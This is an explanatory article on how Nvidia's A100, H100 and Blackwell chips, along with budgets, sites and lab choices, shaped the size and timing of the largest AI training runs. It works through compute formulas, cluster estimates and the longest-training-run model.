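# How Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell chips affected the timing of the largest AI training runs

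## How chips, cluster size and time determine the size of a training run

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A company trains a model by running text and other data through it in batches and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, but there is so much of it that training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips months. Most of those chips come from Nvidia, which announced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the Blackwell generation in 2024. The largest training runs grew enormously over the same years. People disagree about how far each chip's arrival decided when the next larger run could start, since money, electricity,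 building sites and the companies' own plans also affected the timing, but the arithmetic that connects chips to training runs is much less controversial.

An accelerator is a specialized chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed to draw video game graphics. Google makes its own accelerator, the TPU. Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. An A100 can do about 310 trillion of these operations per second.

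One GPU cannot train a large model, first because it has too little memory. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the parameters of a GPT-4-sized model and the other values stored during training take up to 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much takes 135 of them. Engineers therefore split each layer's arithmetic across the GPUs inside a server and put different layers on different servers. They also run many copies of this arrangement on different parts of the data and average the resulting adjustments to the parameters. Splitting a layer requires the fastest connections, which Nvidia calls NVLink. A group of GPUs connected this way is an NVLink domain.

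A cluster is a group of accelerators and the network that connects them so they can work as one machine. According to Patel and Nishball, a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost over $4 billion for the servers alone and needed about 150 megawatts, more than any single data center building could supply for a new installation in mid-2024.

A frontier training run is the final run that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Earlier experiments do not count, although they can use a great deal of computing. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, likewise defines a system's training compute as the FLOP that go into its final version. For a study of growth rates, Epoch AI needed a test it could apply mechanically, so it counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out.

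### The formula

In January 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out how to estimate the size of a run from its hardware:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

Utilization is the share of the theoretical peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. No large cluster comes near 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips and sit idle when something breaks, which happens constantly. Patel and Nishball calculated that if each network link in a new 100,000-GPU cluster failed once in five years on average, the first failure would come after about 26 minutes. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, large runs typically reach 30 to 50%. Utilization on a given chip also rises as its software matures, but going from 30% to 50% makes a run only 1.7 times as large, so the big increases have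 to come from the other three terms.

Training time is also hard to extend. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* describes a model, published by Epoch AI in August 2022, in which a developer must release by a fixed date and chooses when to start training. Starting earlier allows more days of training, but starting later gives the developer better hardware for the same money. Beyond a certain run length, the developer would have done better to start later. Waiting for the next chip can therefore be rational even for a lab that has plenty of the old one.

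The size of a training run can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, it is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (36 followed by 24 zeros). *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that Meta used about 16,000 H100s at 41% utilization. According to the hardware formula, a run of that size would take them roughly 65 days without interruptions.

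### The three chips

A chip's speed depends on how many bits each number uses. BF16, a 16-bit format, is the standard of comparison here. FP8 uses 8 bits, which makes each number less precise and the arithmetic about twice as fast.

| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 14 May 2020 | 22 March 2022 | 18 March 2024 |
| Peak speed, BF16 | 0.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
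| Peak speed, FP8 | no FP8 mode | 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB | 186 GB |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Usual NVLink domain | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| NVLink speed per GPU | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

Large training runs generally don't use sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, so the formula needs the chip's speed without it. Nvidia's A100 datasheet (2021) lists both speeds, and the one with sparsity is twice as high. Nvidia's H100 page lists only the speed with sparsity, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, which has to be halved. The same is true of Nvidia's page on the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs. A Blackwell GPU's speed also depends on how it is packaged. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists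 a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for one with a 1,000-watt limit, rather than 2.5 × 10^15.

The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in BF16, and the GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Each step also multiplied chip power by about 1.7, so speed per watt of chip power rose by factors of only about 1.8 and 1.5. A lab limited by electricity rather than chips therefore gains much less from a new generation than the increase in speed.

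### Three runs worked through

OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4. The figures in circulation go back to a leak that Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, brought out through SemiAnalysis. A repost, *GPT-4 Tokens*, has the training details: about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36% utilization, the low figure partly the result of constant failures and restarts. With values from the middle of those ranges:

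25,000 × 0.31 × 10^15 × 0.33 × (95 × 86,400) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total in the leak, 2.15 × 10^25. Patel and Nishball, writing for the same firm a year later, gave the same total but about 20,000 A100s, which would require a utilization of about 42%. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "speculative", a label for values that could be off by a factor of 31 either way. That range seems too wide if the leak is genuine, because 20,000 to 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 30 to 45% utilization would give a total between 1.5 and 3 × 10^25. The main doubt is whether the leak is genuine, and two reports from one firm are not enough to settle that.

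The other two runs are hypothetical, with round numbers. First, 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 1 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Then the same number of Blackwell GPUs, with nothing else changed:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The H100 run is about 16 times the size of GPT-4's. A factor of 4 comes from using more chips, 3.2 from the faster chip, 1.2 from better utilization and the small remainder from five extra days. The new generation therefore contributed less than the larger cluster did. In the formula, more chips can make up for slower ones, so about 320,000 A100s could do the same run in the same 100 days if they reached the same utilization. The chips alone would draw 128 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s, and they would need a network for three times as many machines. GPT-4's original cluster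 would take more than four years to do the run. Much of the disagreement about timing is about whether labs could in practice have bought, housed and connected that many A100s.

The formula can also be used to calculate how many chips a run needs. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization takes about 290,000 H100s or 116,000 Blackwell GPUs. Josh You of Epoch AI gave a similar estimate of at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Single sites have since reached roughly that capacity. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, or around 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. One run on the whole site for that long would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

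### Two traps in the numbers

Strictly, a "GB200" is a board, which Nvidia calls a superchip, with two Blackwell GPUs and one ordinary processor. But people also write "100,000 GB200s" when they mean 100,000 GPUs. If they mean boards, there are 200,000 GPUs, and the run in the last example doubles to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Power figures often show which meaning is intended. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* gives 2,700 watts for the board and 1,200 watts for each GPU, so 100,000 boards need 270 megawatts before cooling and networking, while 100,000 GPUs alone need 120 megawatts.

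Overlooking the number format can also lead to errors. Patel and Nishball's estimate for 100,000 H100s over 100 days is 6 × 10^26 FLOP, not 3.5 × 10^26, because they assumed FP8, which doubles the chip's peak speed, and a slightly lower utilization of 35%. Both figures are correct. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for format, so two models whose recorded sizes differ by a factor of 1.7 may have used identical clusters for the same length of time. Nvidia's highest figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, is for FP8 with sparsity, so using it for an ordinary BF16 run makes the answer four times too big.

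### Six dates

Arguments about timing often go wrong because "when the H100 came out" can refer to several different moments. Between a new chip and a new model there are at least six:

1. Announcement: Nvidia presents the chip and its specifications.
2. First shipment: the first systems reach customers.
3. Volume supply: deliveries become large enough to fill big clusters.
4. Working cluster: a buyer has installed, connected and tested the chips, and one job can run across all of them.
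5. Start of the run: the lab begins training the final model.
6. Release: the public gets the model, after pretraining on large amounts of data, post-training to shape its skills and behavior, and testing.

The gaps between these dates vary a lot. When Nvidia (2020) announced the A100 on 14 May 2020, it said the chip was already in full production and shipping. Nvidia announced the H100 on 22 March 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2022) and promised systems for the third quarter. That September, Smith (2022) reported for AnandTech that the first systems were now due in October and would contain the slower plug-in card. The faster version, for eight-GPU servers, was to follow later in the year, and Nvidia's own DGX servers in the first quarter of 2023. The H100's expected first shipment therefore differed by up to half a year, depending on the product. For Blackwell, Nvidia (2024) promised on 18 March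 2024 that partners would have products "later this year". In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 racks.

Volume supply is the vaguest of the six. Patel and Nishball's 2025 article places the start of the H100's mass deployment a year before January 2024 (January 2023) in one passage and 23 months before April 2025 (May 2023) in another. The two dates are four months apart, which is longer than GPT-4's training run.

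Comparing chip announcements with model releases can place a model in the wrong chip generation. GPT-4 was trained on the A100, which was on sale from May 2020. *Report on frontier model training* gives 2022 as the year of training, but OpenAI released the model in March 2023, almost three years after the A100's announcement and a year after the H100's. On a chart of announcements and releases, GPT-4 would look like a product of the H100 generation. The dates when the cluster was working and the run started would show the correct generation, but labs seldom publish either.

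## The case that chip generations set the dates

A lab can start a much larger run only when it has a much larger working cluster. People who think chip generations set the dates argue that such clusters become practical when a new accelerator arrives in volume, so the largest runs follow Nvidia's product cycle with a lag of a year or two. The most detailed numbers for this view come from Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training hardware on the forum LessWrong. The labs publish very little, so Nesov works from company announcements, interviews, power figures and prices, and revises his estimates when better reports come in. His posts contain most of the material needed to argue that chips explain much of the timing, though he doesn't think they explain all of it.

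### The largest training systems

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals:

| Year | System | BF16 speed per chip | Combined peak speed | Run it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 (projected) | 400,000 GB200-class GPUs | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |

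The last row was a projection for a site in Abilene, Texas, which the data center company Crusoe was building for OpenAI. Nesov projected 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs there. At the midpoint of that range, combined speed grows about 3.55-fold a year.

Combined speed rose about 14-fold from 2022 to 2024, with faster chips contributing a factor of 3.3 and a larger number of chips a factor of 4.2. It is projected to rise another 10-fold by 2026, with a factor of 2.5 from faster chips and 4 from more chips. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare their shares on a logarithmic scale, where faster chips account for 46% of the first increase and 40% of the projected one.

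That share varies a good deal with the choice of units. Patel and Nishball compared 20,000 A100s using BF16 with 100,000 H100s using FP8 and got a 31.5-fold increase in peak speed. The number of chips rose only 5-fold, so each chip was 6.3 times as fast, which puts the better chip's share at 53%. Counting processor dies instead of GPUs lowers the share. A Blackwell GPU contains two dies, each only about 1.25 times as fast as an H100. By that count, the step to 2026 combines a 1.25-fold increase in speed per die with an 8-fold increase in the number of dies, and the better chip accounts for a tenth of the step.

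A commenter on Nesov's post preferred a third split, forecasting that over the following three years compute would grow 1.35-fold a year from more speed per area of silicon, 1.65-fold from growth in the world's production of AI chips, and 1.5-fold from a rising share of those chips going into one run. Multiplied together, these give about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure, with a quarter of the growth coming from better silicon. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth of training compute at 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 and also attributes it mainly to larger machines.

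The largest system also grew without a change of chip. Nesov's *What o3 Becomes by 2028* (2024) estimates that no training cluster had more than about 30,000 H100s until 2024, when several reached 100,000. That threefold increase doesn't appear in a series with one entry every two years, because each entry comes after a change of chip.

None of these splits can show when a lab would have reached the same speed without the new chip, because they only divide up an increase that happened.

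### Could labs have bought more of the old chip?

Without Blackwell, a lab that wanted a system of 10^21 FLOP/s would need a million H100s instead of 400,000 Blackwell GPUs. Vladimir Nesov put the cost, including networking, at about $45,000 per GPU for a large H100 system and about $55,000 per GPU for GB200 racks. At those prices, the H100 system would cost $45 billion and the Blackwell system $22 billion. The H100s would need about 1.5 gigawatts, at 150 megawatts per 100,000 GPUs. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, his running notes on the forum, gives about 900 megawatts for the 400,000 Blackwell GPUs.

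Doubling the price of a system would delay it but not make it impossible. Nesov calculated that the cost of the largest system was rising 2.35-fold a year, or doubling about every ten months. A lab on the same budget path but restricted to H100s would therefore have reached 10^21 FLOP/s roughly ten months later. This assumes that H100 prices stayed the same and that someone could supply a million of them with enough electricity. The delay would be shorter if prices had fallen and longer if sites or supply had run out.

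Old chips are also an imperfect substitute because very large clusters of them need very large training batches. A batch that is too large wastes arithmetic, because the extra examples barely improve the adjustment to the parameters. Nesov points out that a cluster can only shrink its batches by having several GPUs work on the same piece of text, which is practical only inside an NVLink domain. Meta's 16,000 H100s, in domains of 8, processed about 2,000 sequences of text at a time, or 16 million tokens. At the same ratio, a million H100s would process 125,000 sequences, or a billion tokens, per batch. The 400,000 Blackwell GPUs, in domains of 72, could use batches of about 5,600 sequences, or 45 million tokens, if engineers could spread each sequence over a full rack.

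How much this matters is disputed. One commenter replied that the ordinary network in H100 clusters was good enough for the other ways of dividing the work, and saw no hard problem. Nesov later wrote that large domains are not necessarily very important for pretraining, since bigger batches do less harm as training goes on. He thought GB200 racks mostly provide cheaper compute for pretraining, and also save some time at the start of the run. A lab that could get Blackwell GPUs sooner in ordinary 8-GPU servers might well not wait for the racks.

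### The long wait after GPT-4

New models released in 2023 and most of 2024 were not much better than GPT-4. Nesov calls this period the reign of GPT-4 and attributes it to hardware. OpenAI had about 20,000 A100s in one system and experience using them. For a company without both, he wrote, "no amount of money can let you immediately match this feat". Even 30,000 H100s running for four months at 40% utilization would only provide about 10^26 FLOP, five times GPT-4's total. He estimates that the models labs released in those two years used between one and five times GPT-4's training compute.

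Patel and Nishball gave the same explanation in June 2024, writing that capabilities had stalled because nobody had managed to put much more compute into a single model. But they also reported that OpenAI had obtained more compute since GPT-4 and had mostly put it into smaller, cheaper models such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The pause was therefore partly a choice, at least at OpenAI. They added that data center space and power heavily limited the new clusters. A shortage of sites would have produced the same pause as a shortage of chips, which weakens the pause as evidence for the chip view.

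The clearest direct testimony concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In a talk about training it, recorded in Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a team member said the project had begun about two years earlier, when "we kind of knew that we had a big new cluster coming online". The lab planned the model around a delivery, as one would expect if hardware sets the schedule. Lockwood's notes on the same talk, *GPT 4.5*, quote a passage that fits this explanation less well. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so they had to train across several. OpenAI evidently had the chips before it could put them all in one cluster.

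The chip view also leads to predictions with specific dates. In early 2025 Nesov worked out the earliest release date for a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times GPT-4's compute, which is the increase he expected from the name GPT-5. Training it would take about 200,000 GB200-class GPUs. If they shipped in bulk early in the year and were installed quickly, the model could be released in November, after four months of pretraining and one of post-training.

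OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August, three months before that. Nesov had already allowed that the name might go to a different model, and he now thinks GPT-5 was GPT-4o's base model with much more post-training. Tests of how well OpenAI's models know events from different periods give this some support. The prediction therefore still holds, but only as a claim about the amount of compute. Chip arrival dates show the earliest that a run of a given size could happen, but the lab decides what to release before then and what to call it.

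### Memory for serving the model

Chips also affect a lab's plans after training, because someone has to run the finished model for its users. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPUs must read parameters from their HBM. This memory must hold all the parameters, plus intermediate results for every conversation in progress.

GPUs within an NVLink domain read their shares of the model simultaneously. A model too big for one domain usually runs on a chain of them, each holding some of the layers. The domains take turns, so their reading times add up. Nesov estimates that a GPU in a GB300 rack, a later Blackwell version with more memory, takes about 36 milliseconds to read everything it holds. A model that filled one such rack could therefore generate at most about 28 tokens a second for each user, and one that filled a chain of three racks about 9. Producing several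 tokens per pass raises both speeds but does not close the gap between them. Slow generation is a particular problem for reasoning models, which may produce thousands of tokens before they answer.

The sizes of models that labs would like to train can be compared with the memory available. Most large models now are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For a model that uses one eighth of them, Nesov estimates from published experiments that the best use of a given amount of compute is about 120 training tokens per parameter in use. If N is the number of parameters in use, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens becomes:

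run size = 6 × N × 120N = 720 N²

The 2024 system's 3 × 10^26 FLOP gives N ≈ 650 billion, and the whole model is eight times that, about 5 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte. The same calculation for all three systems gives:

| Run size | Total parameters | Memory at 8 bits | H100 servers (0.64 TB each) | GB200 racks (13.4 TB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
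| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 TB | 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.2 trillion | 5.2 TB | 8 | 0.4 |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 19 trillion | 19 TB | 29 | 1.4 |

These figures exclude the memory needed for users' conversations, so the real requirements are higher. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 just about fits on two H100 servers. A model that makes full use of 100,000 H100s in training needs eight or more of these servers to run, and is slow and expensive to serve on them, but it fits easily in one GB200 rack.

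A lab in that position has less reason to train the largest model it can, and may do better to train a smaller one on more data and wait for the racks. Post-training strengthens the argument. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at problems and training reinforces the ones that succeed, so a model that is slow to serve is also slow to train. Nesov thinks 8-GPU servers could manage long reasoning for models of 1 to 2 trillion parameters, and that GB200 racks raise this to 10 or 20 trillion. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* likewise describes the racks installed in 2026 as making it easy to serve models sized for 2024 training compute. Nesov argues that the step after Blackwell should matter less in this respect, because Blackwell racks are already roughly big enough for the models that Blackwell clusters can train.

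Serving capacity also takes longer to build than training capacity, because a popular model needs far more hardware than one cluster. Nesov estimates that cloud customers can first rent a new system 6 to 9 months after the first deliveries, and that enough systems to serve a large user base are available 12 to 18 months after that. Together, these estimates give a lag of 18 to 27 months from first deliveries. The GB200 rack fits the pattern in Nesov's account, since it came out in 2024 and the gigawatt-scale systems followed only in 2026.

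GPT-4.5 is the best test case. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Lockwood (2026) reasons in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that if profit margins were no higher, GPT-4.5 needed about 15 times as many GPUs as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had probably sized to fit on a single H100 server. This estimate is inferred only from prices, but it's not far from the eight or more servers in the table. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that OpenAI was already considering whether to keep offering the model to developers in the long term.

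GPT-4.5 is also evidence against a strict version of the argument, because OpenAI trained and released it before the company had many racks to run it on. OpenAI may have misjudged how much people would pay. According to its *Introducing GPT-4.5*, the model did not reason before answering, and such models would serve as a foundation for reasoning later. OpenAI did not release a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 when the racks became common, though it probably would have if memory had been the only obstacle.

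The argument has two other weaknesses. First, engineers can exceed the limit by spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many domains so that they work at the same time, though Nesov says he is unsure how much this would reduce speed or raise costs. Second, the labs keep their parameter counts secret, and Nesov often infers a model's size from its price and the hardware available to serve it. For example, he put GPT-5.5 in one size class based on its price and later allowed that it could belong to a bigger one. Sizes inferred this way can't be evidence that hardware determined them.

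### Why not train longer on the old chips?

A run's size depends on time as well as on speed, so a lab that lacks the new chip could start now and let the run go on longer. Sometimes it should. Say a run would take L days on the old chips, and the lab could instead wait w days for the same number of chips that are r times as fast. The new run takes L/r days, so the lab finishes w + L/r days from now. Waiting gets it there sooner if

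w + L/r < L, which means w < L(1 − 1/r)

For the step from the H100 to the GB200, r is 2.5 and the bracket equals 0.6. A 100-day run therefore finishes sooner by waiting if the new cluster will be ready within 60 days, and a 365-day run does if it will be ready within 219 days. For the step from the A100 to the H100, r is 3.2 and the limits are 69 and 251 days.

The same inequality determines whether a lab with a fixed deadline can do a larger run by waiting for the new chips. If the deadline is L days away, the old chips give L days of work and the new ones give the equivalent of r(L − w) old-chip days.

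The answer to the objection is that the longest worthwhile wait grows with L, the time the run would take on the old cluster. A lab that only wants to repeat a 100-day run shouldn't wait long for a new chip. But frontier labs want runs many times larger than their last, which would take much longer on the old cluster. A lab with 100,000 H100s might want a run of 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 Blackwell GPUs could do in 100 days. Its H100s would need 250 days, so it should wait for Blackwell if the new cluster will be ready within 150 days. A run ten times larger than a 100-day run would take 1,000 days on the old cluster, so the lab could wait up to 600 days for the faster chip without finishing later. Training for longer can make up for part of a chip generation's gain, but not for a whole step in Nesov's series.

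The best length for a run therefore also depends on how soon larger systems will arrive. A reply under *What o3 Becomes by 2028* assumed that runs on gigawatt-scale systems would last about 1.5 times as long as earlier ones if labs did not expect even larger systems soon after.

### Epoch AI's longest training run

Epoch AI's fixed-deadline model, introduced earlier, is the best-known treatment of this trade-off. It comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They had hardware improve smoothly instead of in jumps. If the arithmetic per second that a dollar buys grows at rate g, a run that starts at time S and must finish at time T yields, per dollar,

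F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the performance per dollar at the beginning. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives a best length of T − S = 1/g. The waiting rule leads to the same place. If chips improve smoothly, a short wait of w makes them e^(gw) times as good, so 1 − 1/r is approximately gw. The condition becomes w < L × gw, or L > 1/g, and any run longer than 1/g should have started later.

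Counting only hardware improvements, at a growth rate (g) of 0.281 a year, Sevilla and colleagues get a limit of 3.6 years on the length of a training run. No frontier lab trains for nearly that long. The limit becomes realistic only when they add other gains from waiting. Hardware and better training methods together give 1.2 years, hardware and growing budgets give 9.1 months, and all three give 6.5 months. The annual growth rates are 0.28 for hardware, 0.54 for methods and 1.03 for budgets, so hardware accounts for only about 15% of the pressure to keep runs short.

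Budgets matter less if a lab can add new chips to a run already under way, since it then gains nothing by delaying its spending. In that case the limit with all three trends is 10.2 months, according to a calculation the researchers added in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, a later update, leaves out budgets for this reason. It estimates that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and methods 3-fold, which gives a limit of about nine months. It also finds that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If labs then stop lengthening their runs, faster growth will have to come from more chips or better ones.

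For a question about chip generations, the most important assumption is that hardware improves smoothly. In practice, a lab can't wait a month and buy an H100 that is 2% better. It has to wait a year or two for the next chip, which is much better. Sevilla and colleagues expected these jumps to shift the best length for a training run by only a few months. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that they matter more, because new chips come out every one to two years and most runs are much shorter than that. For most runs, no new chip arrives within any delay the lab would consider, so the lab doesn't face a trade-off between starting now and waiting for better hardware.

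That article also tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which fits all but the tightest of the limits. But the average run used a GPU that had come out 2.5 years earlier and gave about half as much performance per dollar as the best available. Developers who answered questions about their practice said they didn't plan around future hardware, because they couldn't predict it. These findings count against the view that labs time their runs to new chips. However, they provide little evidence about the frontier, because the test's group of "large" runs included everything above 10^20 FLOP, and GPT-4 took about 200,000 times that. A lab trying to build the largest model in the world may need the newest chip even though smaller runs don't.

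In a later comment on the article, an Epoch AI researcher still defended a limit of about a year but said that, in practice, developers mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A lab that reasons this way will often not wait, even when the rule favors waiting.

### Price, supply and software

The rule so far assumes that the lab can get as many new chips as it has old ones, that it has unlimited money, and that both kinds of chip run equally well. None of these assumptions holds in the first year of a new generation. Lowering r accounts for each problem.

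Scarce supply is the simplest limit on the gain from a new chip. If a Blackwell GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, a lab that gets half as many Blackwells as it has H100s ends up with a new cluster only 1.25 times as fast, and a lab that gets 40% as many gains no speed at all. Price also reduces the gain. Patel and Nishball calculated that GB200 racks must be 1.6 times as fast as H100s to break even on total cost, so a lab spending a fixed sum would get about 1.56 times the speed (2.5 divided by 1.6).

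Software can matter as much as price. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, H100 utilization for a GPT-3-sized model rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% that December, with no change to the hardware. If a new chip starts at 34% when engineers have already brought the old one to 54%, the new chip's 2.5-fold advantage shrinks to about 1.6-fold.

| Situation | Effective r | Longest worthwhile wait, 100-day run | Longest worthwhile wait, 365-day run |
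|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, equal utilization | 2.5 | 60 days | 219 days |
| Equal spending | 1.56 | 36 days | 131 days |
| Equal numbers, immature software | 1.57 | 36 days | 133 days |
| Half as many new chips | 1.25 | 20 days | 73 days |
| Equal spending and immature software | 0.98 | none | none |

The last row is a rough estimate, because it applies the H100's early utilization to a different product. But it fits Patel and Nishball's assessment in August 2025 that the H100 was the only Nvidia GPU suitable for the very largest runs, even though customers already had the GB200. Once software for the new racks caught up, the ratio at equal spending would return to about 1.6. A lab could therefore have been right to buy H100s early in 2025 and start at once, and so could one that ordered Blackwell racks for a much larger run a year later.

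## The case that money, sites and lab choices set the dates

The waiting rule assumes that a lab wants the largest run it can finish by some date. The labs may not have been in that position, for two main reasons. First, users and experiments needed most of a lab's chips, so it could never spare enough in one place, whatever their generation. Second, from late 2024 the labs preferred smaller runs, because extra post-training improved their models more cheaply than extra pretraining.

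These explanations imply different outcomes if Nvidia had delivered Blackwell a year early. If a shortage of spare chips limited the labs, larger runs would have come somewhat sooner, because the labs would have had more computing power to share out. If the labs preferred smaller runs, they would have used most of the new chips for other work.

### How many chips could a lab spare?

Josh You estimated in Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A 10^27 FLOP run, roughly what the earlier trend implied for GPT-5, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and OpenAI would probably have had to tie up around half its fleet for three months. Josh You said that this "would be pretty irresponsible".

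Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference, or running finished models for users. That would take 220,000 GPUs and leave 280,000 for everything else. A training run on 200,000 of those would leave 80,000 for all of the company's experiments and post-training. A 100-day run on H100s at 40% utilization needs about 290,000 GPUs, which is more than the 280,000 left after inference.

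The inference share matters a lot but is uncertain. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, inference accounts for $1.8 billion of $6.8 billion, or 26%. At that share, inference would leave 370,000 GPUs, and a training run on 200,000 of them would leave 170,000 for other research. Giving up that much research capacity would still be a heavy sacrifice, but a lab that badly wanted the larger model could have made it.

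The chips also have to be close together for a run to be efficient. According to Transformer, xAI's Colossus in Memphis was probably the only single data center in 2025 large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Other labs would have had to link several sites and accept some loss of efficiency, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. A new chip helps less when a site's power is the limit. An H100 takes about 1.5 kilowatts of site power and a Blackwell GPU in a rack takes about 2.25, so refilling the same building with Blackwell GPUs would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, even though each GPU is about 2.5 times as fast.

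OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT. You pointed out that repeating this every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which is unrealistic. Every three years might be feasible but would still require almost fivefold annual growth. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A lab whose purchases grow fivefold a year therefore has to double its share of the world's new chips every year, which it can't do for long. If its share stays constant, a 100-fold increase takes about five years. You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

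Faster chips account for part of that 2.5-fold growth, so Nvidia's schedule still matters under this explanation. A late generation would slow the growth of every fleet, but fleets would still grow because labs could keep buying the older chip.

OpenAI's compute shortage seems to have eased quickly. Epoch AI later converted the company's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their speed. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 17% of that capacity for 100 days. If the total number of spare chips had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have started such a run well before 2027. But a company-wide total doesn't show how many of the chips were in one place.

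### Money and building sites

Money alone probably did not stop OpenAI from doing a training run on 290,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI assumes in its breakdown that an H100 cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour to rent. At $2, the run would have cost about $1.4 billion, a little over a quarter of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, including models the company never released. They found that the share was also low at two much smaller Chinese companies, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments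 tend to keep the chips less busy.

A lab with this sort of budget can make its final run several times larger without buying new chips, but only by running fewer experiments, which can be a mistake. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has argued that a lab needs the experiments to be sure of its methods before it commits to a large run. xAI's Grok 4 may be an example of a large run made without enough of this preparation. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model had used, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI had put too little work into its algorithms.

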